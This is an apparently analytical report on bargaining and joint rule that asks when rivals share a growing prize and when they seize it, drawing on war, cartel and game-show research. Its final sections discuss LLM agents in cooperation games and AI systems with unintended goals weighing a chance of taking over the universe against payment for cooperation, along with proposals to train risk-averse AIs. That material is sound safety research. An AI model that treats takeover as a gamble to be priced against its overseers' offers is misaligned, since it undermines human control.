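The best offer between rivals who look alike may be an unequal one. Kamranzadeh and Zheng (2025), in *Unequal Peace*, study a mediator who knows only that two contestants' hidden strengths come from the same distribution. The best proposal offers one of them much more than the other. The favoured one always accepts, because accepting no longer looks like an admission of weakness, while the other accepts only occasionally. So when strength is hidden, an equal split may be a convention that rivals can risk when little is at stake, rather than the safest arrangement.

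### Costs that rise with the prize

All this assumes that the cost of war stays the same while the prize grows. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), assumes instead that fighting destroys a fraction d of whatever the sides are fighting over. War is then worth p(1 − d) of the prize to A, so the size of the prize no longer affects what share A will accept. When p is 0.9, A will accept half of an islet or a continent if war would destroy at least four ninths of it (about 44 per cent), and will reject half of either if war would destroy less.

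Which assumption is better depends on the prize. A war over a city or a power station may wreck it, and the loss is greater when the prize is worth more. But the cost of marching a regiment over a mountain pass is about the same whatever the valley beyond is worth. Rivals also tend to fight harder for valuable things, so the cost of war probably rises somewhat with the prize in most disputes. The size of the prize still matters if the cost rises more slowly than the value.

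A one-off cost can also look small beside a prize that yields benefits for a very long time. Powell notes this about an earlier model of Fearon's, in which states bear the cost of war once and the winner keeps the territory for good. As the states become more patient, that cost becomes negligible relative to the future benefits. The discount factor measures patience as the weight, between 0 and 1, that a ruler gives to a benefit one period later. An income of 1 a year for ever, starting now, is worth 10 to a ruler whose yearly discount factor is 0.9, 25 at 0.96 and 100 at 0.99. If p is 0.9 and a war would cost A 10, A is just willing to accept an equal split of this income at 0.96 but prefers to fight at 0.99. A territory with a modest income can therefore be a high stake for a patient dynasty, especially if it expects the income to grow.

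### Taking turns and drawing lots

The bargaining range doesn't help much if the prize can't be divided. But claimants can take turns or draw lots, and Fearon notes that either method creates shares between all and nothing. Mafia families apparently avoided wars among themselves by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War, the candidates could in principle have alternated, perhaps with one ruling for three years and then the other for one. Probably nobody thought of this, because alternating kings would have broken too many conventions.

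When two sides take equal turns, the side that goes first gets more value because the other has to wait. If δ is the discount factor from one turn to the next, the first side gets 1/(1 + δ) of the total value. With six-month turns, as on Pheasant Island, that share is very close to half. With 25-year turns and a yearly discount factor of 0.97, it is about 68 per cent. Rivals who value the prize highly would therefore do better to keep the turns short.

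Fearon accepted that indivisibility could in principle cause a war, though he doubted that it often did. Powell argues that it never explains a war by itself. A war over an indivisible prize is a lottery in which the fighting destroys part of what the winner gets. Drawing lots with the same odds would give each side the same chance of winning without that destruction, so there is always a deal that both prefer to war. The obstacle is a commitment problem, because neither side can bind itself to accept the result if it loses. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

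The larger the prize is relative to the cost of fighting, the more tempted the loser is to fight. Suppose the two people in Fearon's example toss a coin for the $100. The loser gets nothing from the toss, but starting a fight would still be worth $30 to them on average. They would have no reason to fight only if the prize were $40 or less, which is twice the $20 cost of fighting.

Rotation is much easier to sustain, because the side without the prize will soon get it back. If two equally strong sides have a discount factor of 0.9 from one turn to the next, the side giving up the prize at a handover can still expect about 47 per cent of the prize's future value. A war would bring it 50 per cent minus the cost of fighting, so handing over is the better choice as long as the prize is worth no more than 38 times that cost. This calculation is the report's own extension of Powell's argument, and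 it assumes that holding the prize doesn't make a side harder to beat. A fortress would violate that assumption, because the side inside could shut the gate when its turn ended.

People in experiments keep such bargains more often than theory predicts. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *When parity promotes peace*, let pairs of people toss a coin for a prize instead of paying to compete for it. Theory predicted that people of similar strength would agree to the toss and that a much stronger person would refuse it. The option prevented only some of the conflicts between near-equals, but it also reduced conflict between very unequal pairs. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment problems in conflict resolution*, later made the settlement non-binding, and people often stuck to it anyway. Choosing to join the procedure made groups more likely to avoid conflict, but only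 when joining cost them something. People may feel bound by what they have paid for, or perhaps only those who mean to comply will pay. Laboratory prizes are small, so the results can't show that states would keep their word over a rich province.

### The cost of guarding a shared prize

The basic model also assumes that peace costs nothing. Slantchev points out that rivals often have to maintain armies to deter attack, and that over many years this may cost more than a war that removes the threat. There may then be no bargaining range, which is an exception to the rule that one always exists.

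The need to guard a share lowers the limit on the prize that A and B can share equally. Let G_A be what A would spend over the years on guarding its share against B, all of which a war would save. The most valuable prize they can share equally is then worth (C_A − G_A)/(p − ½). If p is 0.9, a war costs A 10 and guarding costs it 4, this limit falls from 25 to 15. If both sides together would spend more on guarding than on fighting, no division of any prize will satisfy them both.

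In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower told his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The United States kept paying for deterrence without going to war with the Soviet Union or becoming a dictatorship, so heavy military spending doesn't make war inevitable. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, describe the trade-off states face. War locks in the winner's gains and ends the need to arm, but it is destructive and stops trade between the two sides. Peace preserves trade, but the states must repeatedly renegotiate the settlement under the threat of war. Lost trade is therefore part of the cost of fighting, and for neighbours such as France and Spain today it would far exceed the value of anything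 they rule jointly.

A prize of little value usually costs little to guard. Pheasant Island needs no garrison, and the ban on fortresses in Andorra spared its lords an expensive competition in building them. But removing the guards also makes a prize easier to seize, which lowers C_A along with G_A. An agreement to leave a shared prize undefended is safe only if something other than its own defences keeps C_A high, such as a neighbour who would go to war over it.

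## What growth in the prize does to a sharing deal

A division that suits two partners today may not suit them once the prize has grown, and patient rulers will anticipate that growth. Whether growth protects or undermines joint rule depends mainly on what a partner can gain by breaking the agreement.

Suppose Arle and Borne, the two invented kingdoms from the opening example, now share the tolls of a road equally. The tolls come to V this year and grow at a yearly rate g. If each crown's discount factor is δ, next year's tolls are worth β = δ(1 + g) times as much to it now as this year's. With a discount factor of 0.9 and growth of 5 per cent, β is 0.945. β must be below 1, or the total value of the tolls would be infinite. Present and future tolls are then worth V/(1 − β) in total, and each crown's share is worth half of that. The arithmetic is this report's own.

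### A cheat that brings one year's income

Suppose that Arle can pocket a whole year's tolls before Borne notices, and that Borne then blocks its end of the road for good. Cheating brings Arle V once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement brings it half the tolls every year, so Arle will keep it if

V/[2(1 − β)] ≥ V, which means β ≥ ½

With a discount factor of 0.9 and no growth, Arle's share is worth five years' tolls, while cheating gains only one year's. That ratio doesn't depend on the size of the tolls, so a deal to share a footbridge that earns a few crowns is as safe as a deal to share a highway that carries half the continent's trade. This counts against the simple low-stakes account.

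Steady growth makes the agreement safer because it adds to the future shares that a ruler would lose by cheating, without adding to this year's haul. A king of Arle who expects rebels to depose him soon might have a discount factor of only 0.4. Without growth, his share is worth 0.83V, so he will cheat. If the tolls grow by 30 per cent a year, β rises to 0.52 and his share is worth 1.04V, just enough to deter him from cheating.

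Sharing is harder with more partners, because a partner with a share s will keep the agreement only if β is at least 1 − s. If ten crowns shared the road's tolls equally, β would have to be at least 0.9. If the smallest share was a fifth of the tolls, the crown that held it would need a β of at least 0.8 and would be the most likely to cheat, even if it was also the weakest. In the bargaining model of war, by contrast, the partner most likely to break the agreement is the one whose share is too small for its strength.

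The threat to block the road is weakened by the fact that Borne would lose its tolls too. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, call cooperation of this kind fragile, partly because it does not survive renegotiation. Once Arle has cheated, both crowns would be better off making up and reopening the road, and if Arle expects that, the threat is much less of a deterrent. The closure need not be permanent to work, though. At a β of 0.9, closing the road for two years would deter Arle, but one year would not be enough.

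### One very good year

Now suppose that the tolls do not grow, but that a great pilgrimage brings in k times the usual amount this year. By cheating now, Arle gains an extra kV/2. It loses V/2 in every later year, and those losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) times V/2 today. The agreement therefore holds only if

k ≤ δ/(1 − δ)

With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 9, so a year with ten times the usual tolls gives Arle a reason to cheat. The limit is 4 at 0.8 and 19 at 0.95. A brief windfall is more dangerous than a lasting increase of the same size. If the tolls rose tenfold and stayed there, the punishment would also rise tenfold, and the agreement would be as safe as before.

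In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), Rotemberg and Saloner found the same problem in cartels. Their firms keep prices high without a contract. Any firm can cut its price slightly and take the whole market for one period, but the competition that follows leaves nobody a profit. A firm will do this if the profits it takes from the others in that period are worth more than its own future profits from colluding. With two firms and steady profits in normal times, this is exactly the condition for the toll road. Rotemberg and Saloner assume that firms can't use today's demand to predict tomorrow's, so a boom increases the temptation to cheat without changing the punishment.

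Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel does not have to collapse when demand is high. It can lower its price until members no longer gain by undercutting each other, giving up some profit to keep the rest. Joint owners of a silver mine could similarly dig less ore in a year of very high prices, so that neither had much to run off with. But Rotemberg and Saloner also describe a cruder cartel, which can only charge the full monopoly price or compete, and which stops colluding whenever demand is high. Its members expect this to happen again, so they have less future profit to lose by cheating, and collusion fails more often. Joint rule is probably closer to the cruder cartel, since two states can't easily suspend part of a veto for a good year.

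Rotemberg and Saloner point to price wars that broke out when demand was high, among American railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s. Economists had usually expected price wars in recessions. Cement was supposed to be the classic industry whose cartels broke down in slumps, yet Rotemberg and Saloner found that its prices tended to be lower in good times. Three industries can't settle the matter, but they show that high demand doesn't guarantee that firms will cooperate.

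### Expecting decline

Booms and slumps usually last for a while, so today's demand helps predict tomorrow's. Haltiwanger and Harrington, in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, changed the model to allow for this. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to collude in a recession, because they would then lose relatively little profit in a price war. At the same level of demand, the highest price a cartel can sustain is therefore lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

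*Collusion over the Business Cycle* reconciles the two results. This 1997 paper models a market that switches at random between fast and slow growth. The highest prices a cartel can sustain may rise in booms if fast growth tends to continue, and may fall if growth tends to reverse. The paper treats Rotemberg and Saloner's booms as brief shocks within these longer phases. The difference is much like that between a toll road whose traffic grows steadily and one that gets a single year of pilgrims.

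With a discount factor of 0.9, the agreement between Arle and Borne fails if their tolls shrink by more than about 44 per cent a year. If the tolls shrink by 20 per cent a year, a half-share is still worth 1.79V, well above the V that a crown could take by cheating. If a new sea route halves the traffic every year, a half-share is worth only 0.91V, so each crown gains more by cheating. Partners who expect a prize to become worthless soon may therefore be less reliable than partners who expect it to become very valuable.

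A known end date is worse. If both crowns know what year the road will close, nothing deters them from cheating that year. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to behave well the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year back to the present. A fixed-term treaty has the same weakness unless its parties expect to renew it.

### A winner who keeps everything

In all these examples a cheat soon loses the road. A seizable prize is one whose whole future value a party can take by a single successful move. Suppose that Arle can attack at a cost of C and has a probability q of winning. The winner then keeps every future toll and the loser gets nothing. Attacking pays if

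(q − ½)V/(1 − β) > C

In the table, this year's tolls are 1, the discount factor is 0.9, Arle has a 0.6 chance of winning, and an attack costs Arle 2.

| Yearly growth | Value of all the tolls | Arle's gain from attacking, before costs | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | 6.9 | 0.7 | no |
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | no |
| 5% | 18.2 | 1.8 | no |
| 8% | 35.7 | 3.6 | yes |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | yes |

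The agreement breaks down when growth reaches about 5.6 per cent, even though the road earns no more this year than it would without growth. A forecast of growth can therefore be enough to end the deal. The size of the prize now matters too, because doubling the tolls doubles the gain from attacking but leaves the cost of an attack unchanged.

Even slow growth will eventually end the agreement unless the cost of attacking keeps up with the tolls. If that cost stays fixed and the tolls grow at 5 per cent a year, they pass 1.1 after two years, and an attack is then profitable. At 2 per cent the agreement lasts about 25 years, and at 1 per cent about 60. Borne can work out these dates too and may decide not to wait for them.

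A bigger share for Arle can also save the agreement, provided that Arle is the stronger side. At 8 per cent growth, Arle would be content with 54.4 per cent of the tolls instead of half, and it would never need more than 60 per cent, however valuable the road became. But if neither kingdom is stronger and each would have a 60 per cent chance of winning by striking first, every concession to Arle gives Borne more reason to attack, and no division is safe once growth passes 5.6 per cent. Rapid growth is therefore most dangerous when surprise gives the attacker an advantage.

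Many seizures fall between a one-year theft and a permanent conquest. Suppose Arle can take the road without a fight, but Borne will find allies and drive it out for good after some years. With no growth, Arle will prefer to share if it expects to hold the road for six years or less. That limit rises to about 12 years with growth of 5 per cent and about 24 with growth of 8 per cent, because Arle would lose the road just as it was becoming very valuable. Growth therefore still favours sharing, as long as someone can undo a seizure in reasonable time.

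### War as an investment

A ruler who attacks to seize a prize is making a kind of investment, accepting losses now for a better position later. In *Conflict without Misperception or Incomplete Information* (2000), Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas model war this way, over a limited number of periods in which the winner of a fight is stronger afterwards. Neither side misjudges the other, but they may still fight, because a victory would end the rivalry that a peaceful settlement leaves in place. They are more likely to fight the more they care about the future. Students of repeated games usually expect the opposite, since people who care more about the future also have more to lose from retaliation.

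The 2005 paper by McBride and Skaperdas extends the argument to a contest with no end date. Two armed groups compete for a country's yearly output. They can make any payment to each other, but neither can bind itself to disarm. A war destroys part of one year's output and eliminates the loser, after which the winner never has to buy weapons again. McBride and Skaperdas show that the groups will fight if the arms spending that victory would save is worth more than the damage. If D is the damage and R is what the two sides together spend on arms each year, they fight when

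δR/(1 − δ) > D

This creates a problem for the low-stakes account. If arms spending is fixed, a smaller prize makes war more likely, because war would destroy less. McBride and Skaperdas offer this as one reason poor countries have so many civil wars. When they let the groups choose how much to spend, the groups arm in proportion to the prize, and its size drops out of the condition.

Both versions assume that war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. If the damage did not depend on the prize, a small prize would no longer make war attractive. The result also applies only to a prize that its holders have to guard, so it does not cover Pheasant Island.

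Growth has much the same effect as patience in this model. If output, arms spending and war damage all grow at the same rate, β replaces δ. McBride and Skaperdas (2014) calculate in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* that when a war would destroy half of one year's output, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles each side's arms spending. Growth of about 5.6 per cent a year would have the same effect on rulers whose discount factor stayed at 0.9.

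Heavier arming might also make war more destructive, a possibility McBride and Skaperdas leave out. *The Costs of Conflict*, a follow-up to their work, finds that cooperation is more likely if the damage rises with the amount of arms. A growing prize could then lead the sides to spend more on arms in peacetime without making war more likely.

The 2014 paper also reports an experiment with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They competed in pairs for a prize of 100 points a round, and each chose to split or to "flip". If both split, each got half the prize minus a fee of 30 for arms, so 20 points in every round. If either flipped, a random draw picked a winner. In the first round, fighting destroyed 30 points of the prize and both students still paid the fee, so the winner got 40 points and the loser lost 30. In any later round, the winner got all 100 points and paid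 no fee, and the loser got nothing. The students chose only once per match, knowing the probability that each round would lead to another.

| Chance of another round | Expected points if both split | Expected points if either flips | Choices to flip | Pairs that both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

In theory, flipping becomes the better choice when the chance of another round passes one third. As predicted, the students' behaviour changed sharply when that chance rose from 0 to 0.5. It hardly changed between 0.5 and 0.75, although the average gain from flipping rose from 15 points to 75. Thirty-nine of the 72 students flipped more often at both higher probabilities than at zero. Because one person could start a fight alone, peace was rarer than individual choices to keep it.

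The prize stayed at 100 points a round, so the experiment tested a longer future rather than a growing prize. The two have the same effect in the model, but people might react more strongly to a prize they can see growing. The rules also meant that one lucky draw would remove the loser for good, while few real wars end that way.

That rule seems to matter a great deal. McBride and Skaperdas took their three probabilities from an earlier experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, in which people played the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. People cooperated more when another round was more likely, and a victim of cheating was still around to retaliate. In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (2014), Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden studied people who could either produce goods or fight over them. When the same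 people met repeatedly, they put much less effort into fighting, and some groups stopped altogether, often after a good deal of conflict at first. To reach peace, players had to leave themselves open to attack and refrain from taking what defeated opponents had.

### Whether people respond to the size of the stake

If a player cares only about the payoffs in a game, multiplying them all by the same number should not change what the player does. That is why V cancelled out when a cheat could take only one year's tolls. But real people also care about their reputations and consciences, which may not grow in value with the prize.

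Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied 574 decisions on the British game show *Golden Balls*, which offered larger sums than most researchers can afford. At the end of each episode, two contestants secretly chose whether to split a jackpot or steal it. If both chose to split, each got half. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Whatever the size of the jackpot and whatever the other contestant chose, stealing paid at least as much as splitting. The average jackpot was £13,416. The largest was £100,150, which one contestant stole from another who had chosen to split.

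Overall, 53 per cent of contestants chose to split. The figure was 73 per cent for jackpots of up to £500, but fell to about 45 per cent for larger jackpots and stayed roughly level above £1,500.

Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that contestants want to look good on television and will give up money to do so when the jackpot is small. Looking greedy then works like the fixed cost of an attack on the toll road, which outweighs the gain from stealing a small jackpot but not a large one. This explains why sharing falls as the jackpot grows, but not why it then levels off. Nearly half the contestants were still willing to share when the jackpot was worth more than most people earned in a year, so their willingness can't have depended on a small stake. But no contestant played for a stake close to the value of a province, and each played only once, so we can't learn from the show whether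 a long partnership would survive a growing jackpot.

Whether a prize seemed small also depended on the setting. Five hundred pounds was more than the median British worker earned in a week, but it seemed like "peanuts" on a show where the jackpot might have reached £50,000. In the early episodes, doubling the largest jackpot contestants could have played for made them over 12 percentage points more likely to split the one they actually got. This effect faded as the series went on, probably because later contestants had watched the show and knew what to expect. So contestants seem to have judged the prize partly by comparing it with other sums they had in mind. A ruler with forty provinces might judge the value of a forty-first in the same way.

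Most earlier research found that stake size had no effect. Van den Assem and colleagues review experiments with stakes of up to several months' wages, many run in poor countries where researchers could afford such amounts. The main exception was a game in which one person proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. In that game, people were more willing to accept a small share when the total was large. This is mildly encouraging for unequal sharing of a valuable prize, since it suggests that resentment of a poor deal matters less when rejecting the deal means giving up more.

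### Language-model agents

People increasingly use language models to negotiate for them, so researchers have begun to study how these agents react to stakes. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. They multiplied the payoffs by ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000 and ran 10,000 games of ten rounds each, in five languages. They also told each agent, in one line, that it was either cooperative or selfish.

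The scale affected all five models, though it should have made no difference. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27 per cent of its decisions at its least cooperative scale and in 91 per cent at its most cooperative. GPT-5.4 Nano ranged from 44 to 68 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 68 to 87 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 varied by less than ten percentage points. Grok and GPT became more cooperative as the numbers grew, and Qwen became slightly less so. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) had already reported, from tests at only three scales, that cooperation varied with incentives in three older models.

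The models were probably not responding to high stakes as such. Most of the change happened at or below the original scale, where many payoffs were decimals, and results followed no consistent pattern as the payoffs rose from there to a thousand times their original size. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the instruction called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. Han and colleagues suggest that how models process small decimals may partly explain this, though their design can't confirm it. The payoffs were also penalties in an imaginary police interrogation, so no model stood to gain or lose anything real.

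Other experiments varied conditions that should affect cooperation, and often found no effect. In *CoopEval* (2026), repeating a game helped sustain cooperation between models, but the probability of another round made no difference to how much it helped. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) put models in groups that had to pay into a common fund to avoid a shared loss. Most models paid roughly their fair share whatever the risk of the loss, even when the risk was zero.

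*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Google's and OpenAI's models responded in opposite ways in a repeated prisoner's dilemma as the chance that a match would end after each round rose from 10 to 75 per cent. Google's Gemini became steadily more ruthless and finally cheated every time, as game theory recommends, while OpenAI's models became more forgiving and finally cooperated every time. Several of the models in these studies were small or are now old, and stronger ones may follow incentives more closely. If they do, they will probably be better at protecting a shared prize when anyone who seized it would soon lose it, and quicker to seize the prize when they could keep it.

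## Whether the rulers want more than half

Arle and Borne have so far valued twice the tolls exactly twice as much, which is why growth in the road's income made seizing it more tempting. Most people have diminishing returns instead, meaning each further unit of a prize is worth less to them than the one before. If rulers are the same, half of a vast prize might give them nearly everything they want, which would make it easier to share than a modest one.

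### Drexler's argument

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk on how AI could change conflicts over resources, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) imagines two parties who each hold half of a stock of resources. If the stock grows by 50 per cent and one party takes 90 per cent of it, the other keeps less than a third of what they had. If the stock grows a thousandfold, the same division leaves the other with 200 times what they had. Drexler calls outcomes in which everyone gains hugely "Paretotopia". A party heading for such an outcome would get little extra satisfaction from taking everything, and would have to risk a conflict to do it. Drexler concludes that each party should aim for a division the others find reasonably fair.

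Drexler measures satisfaction by the logarithm of resources, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount of satisfaction. If the total stock grows by half, taking 90 per cent of it brings almost two and a half times the gain in satisfaction that an equal split would. If the stock grows a thousandfold, taking 90 per cent brings a gain less than 9 per cent larger than an equal split would.

A fuller article with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), acknowledges in a footnote that logarithms alone do not establish the conclusion. Going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 is as large a gain on a logarithmic scale as going from $100 million to $200 million, yet most people on $100,000 would care far more about the first. The article concludes that the value of an outcome depends on people's situation when they choose. Its argument therefore requires them to make something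 like a single decision about the whole expansion before it happens. Joint rule does not easily meet this condition, because the partners decide again every year whether to keep the deal, and by the time each has $100 million a year, $200 million may look attractive.

### A sure half against a gamble

Suppose that a ruler can keep half of a prize V for certain or gamble on the whole, with a probability q of getting everything and otherwise nothing. Leave the cost of fighting aside. If u(V) is what the whole prize is worth to the ruler, they will gamble when

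q > u(V/2)/u(V)

The table gives this threshold for four kinds of ruler. The calculations in this section are this report's own, except those credited to a named source.

| Prize, V | Linear value, V | Square root, √V | Logarithmic, ln(1 + V) | Bounded, V/(V + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

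A ruler with linear value gambles whenever the odds are better than even, however large the prize. The square-root ruler has diminishing returns and is more cautious, but growth in the prize doesn't change their choice either, because the whole is always worth 1.41 times as much as half. Growth strongly affects only the ruler with bounded value, whose satisfaction cannot exceed 1. Half of a prize of 100 already gives them 0.98.

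A ruler with logarithmic utility is an intermediate case. They always want more, but as the prize grows, the first half becomes more and more valuable to them, while the second half adds at most a fixed amount of utility. They therefore have more to lose, so the threshold slowly rises.

These results partly reverse the low-stakes account. A ruler with bounded value and a 90 per cent chance of winning will gamble for a prize smaller than 8 but will prefer a sure half of anything larger. Diminishing returns do very little to discourage a ruler from gambling for a small prize. If V is the prize as a multiple of what the ruler already owns, the logarithmic column describes a ruler who cares about total wealth. For a valley worth 2 per cent of Arle's other possessions, the threshold is 0.502, almost the same as with linear value. So diminishing returns can hardly explain why joint rule lasted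 in Andorra or on Pheasant Island. Fearon's bargaining model also allows for rulers who dislike risk, and their caution widens the range of deals they will accept.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, applies the same comparison to the United States and China. In its example, each country starts with 10 units of resources. One will gain a decisive lead and end up with 10,000 while the other falls to 1, unless they agree beforehand to take 5,000 each. If value is logarithmic in resources and the odds are even, the gamble is worth the same to each side as a certain 100 units. Both prefer the equal split as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent.

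This range depends on how badly the loser fares. If the loser kept 1,000 units instead of 1, the United States would gamble at anything above 70 per cent. A reputation for treating losers generously would therefore make a contest more attractive.

Each side's odds of winning will also change after the two sign. Forethought calculates that when the odds are even, 9,800 of the 10,000 units are left after each side gets the least it would accept. When one side is 99 per cent certain to win, only 879 are left, because that side would accept no less than about 91 per cent of the total. Forethought concludes that rivals should make such deals early, while neither knows who is ahead. But it accepts that a power which later became confident of taking most of the resources would have a strong reason to break the agreement, so diminishing returns can persuade both sides to sign without persuading the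 eventual leader to comply.

### What rich people still want

Drexler's argument is strongest for ordinary personal wants. Nobody needs a whole galaxy to live comfortably, so someone who cared only about food, health and entertainment would gain almost nothing from a second one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that the people who decide how society develops after advanced AI will be millions or even billions of times richer than people are now. It likewise says that most self-interested wants have rapidly diminishing returns.

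But as those wants are satisfied, people spend more on wants that extra resources still help to satisfy. The want with the most slowly diminishing returns then determines how much they care about a bigger share. People often assume that this want is altruistic, but *Convergence and Compromise* gives several selfish examples. Somebody might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to collect galaxies or build ever more shrines to themselves. Wealth has not made today's billionaires especially generous, either. They give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return.

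A weak want of this kind can undo the effect of all the others. If the ruler with bounded value also has a linear want worth 0.001 per unit of the prize, that want accounts for only 0.2 per cent of the prize's value to the ruler when V is 1, and the threshold is still 0.67. The threshold rises to 0.95 when V is 100, but falls to 0.75 at 1,000 and 0.55 at 10,000. As the prize grows, the ruler first becomes content with half, then becomes almost as willing to gamble as someone with purely linear value. We could therefore learn little about how people would behave with an enormous prize by watching how they behave with moderately large ones.

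### States that care about rank

Scholars of international relations have long argued about whether states want to do well or to do better than their rivals. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco proposed that a state values a deal at its own gain minus k times the amount by which its partner gains more. A state with a high k may refuse a deal that benefits it because the deal benefits its partner more.

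With Grieco's formula and linear value, concern for rank doesn't change a state's willingness to gamble on winning everything. It makes losing worse, but it makes winning better by the same amount, and it doesn't affect the value of an equal split, which leaves neither state ahead. A state therefore prefers the gamble to an equal split only when its chance of winning is above 0.5, whatever the value of k.

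A concern for rank threatens joint rule more when a state's other wants can be satisfied. Suppose a state places a bounded value on resources and also values complete dominance at 1, equality at 0 and complete subordination at −1. Rank then matters to it about as much as everything else combined. For a prize of 100, its threshold is 0.66, compared with 0.99 if it didn't care about rank. No amount of growth will raise the threshold above two thirds, because growth can't put both states first. Even if rank mattered only a tenth as much, the threshold could never pass 0.92.

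The 2024 article on Paretotopia acknowledges this limit, calling the desire for power over others "problematic". Growth could make everyone better off while preserving the existing order. Drexler imagines billionaires building starships while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. This would satisfy people who want to keep their present rank, but not two powers that each want the top place.

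Whether a state would accept half depends a good deal on why it cares about rank. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states need not value rank for its own sake. A state may worry about its partner's larger gain because the partner could turn that gain into military strength, and the worry should fade when the losses from using force would outweigh the benefits. Duncan Snidal argued in the same year that relative gains matter most between two rivals and much less in a larger group. If Powell is right, protection against attack could make a state content with half, but no such protection would satisfy a government that simply wants to be first.

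### Moral views on which more is always better

On some moral views, twice the resources do twice as much good. A total utilitarian, for example, thinks a second galaxy full of happy lives is worth as much as the first. A ruler with this view may be the hardest partner to satisfy, even if they have no interest in luxury or glory, because they will risk their half for any better-than-even chance of controlling everything.

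Even so, rulers with different moral views can sometimes do better than splitting the prize in half. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* considers deep ecologists, who want to leave nature alone, and campaigners who want to reduce wild animal suffering. In a winner-takes-all contest at even odds, each can expect a value of 50. If the campaigners choose the methods that interfere least with what the ecologists care about, both can get 60 for certain. A ruler who values the prize linearly would then gamble only if their chance of winning was above 60 per cent.

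The gain can be much larger if one side is easy to satisfy. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical case in which most people want a utopia by ordinary moral standards and a smaller group is utilitarian. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other reachable galaxy, which would give each side nearly everything it wanted. But this is an extremely unequal partition, and joint rule with equal votes would probably serve both groups worse.

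Partners with different attitudes to risk should not always take equal shares either. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie values resources linearly and Bob values them logarithmically, and each will receive either 100 units or 10, depending on the size of the prize. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if the prize is large, and Annie agrees to give Bob 8 if it is small. The deal raises Annie's expected holding from 55 units to 66. Bob's prospect was worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units before the deal, and is worth as much as a guaranteed 35.5 after it. Fixing equal shares for every size of prize would rule out this trade.

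Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* makes one argument of this kind for pooling resources. It describes people who each own a distant galaxy and care mostly about their own projects, but also somewhat about a good they all value. Each would spend their galaxy on themselves, yet they might all prefer an agreement under which everyone funds the common good. They would need a way to make that agreement, but they could each keep ownership of their own galaxy.

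### AI systems that are cheap to satisfy

An AI system with goals its developers did not intend could also lay claim to the prize. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) assumes for one result that such goals are insatiable. Others hope to influence how much AI systems want.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to have sharply diminishing returns from money, computing power and other resources. An AI that valued resources linearly and had a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe would cooperate only if offered more than half of it. Thornley and MacAskill would instead aim for the value function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This value never exceeds 1, so a 50 per cent chance of the universe is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance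 that people will keep a promise to pay it, an offer of about $394 is worth slightly more to it than that chance of the universe.

An AI with this function makes the same choices between gambles no matter how much it owns, so paying it does not make it more willing to take risks. Developers would not need to match this function exactly. If the number 0.01 were 10,000 times smaller, the price of cooperation would rise to about $3.94 million, which could still be worth paying for a very capable worker. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because the AI would then rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come.

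Whether training can produce such an AI is less clear. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models, two Qwen and two Gemma, to behave as if they always had the description in front of them. A typical test question gives the model an imaginary bank balance of $70,000. The model can take an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000, and it loses the whole balance if its choice fails. It is supposed to take the first option.

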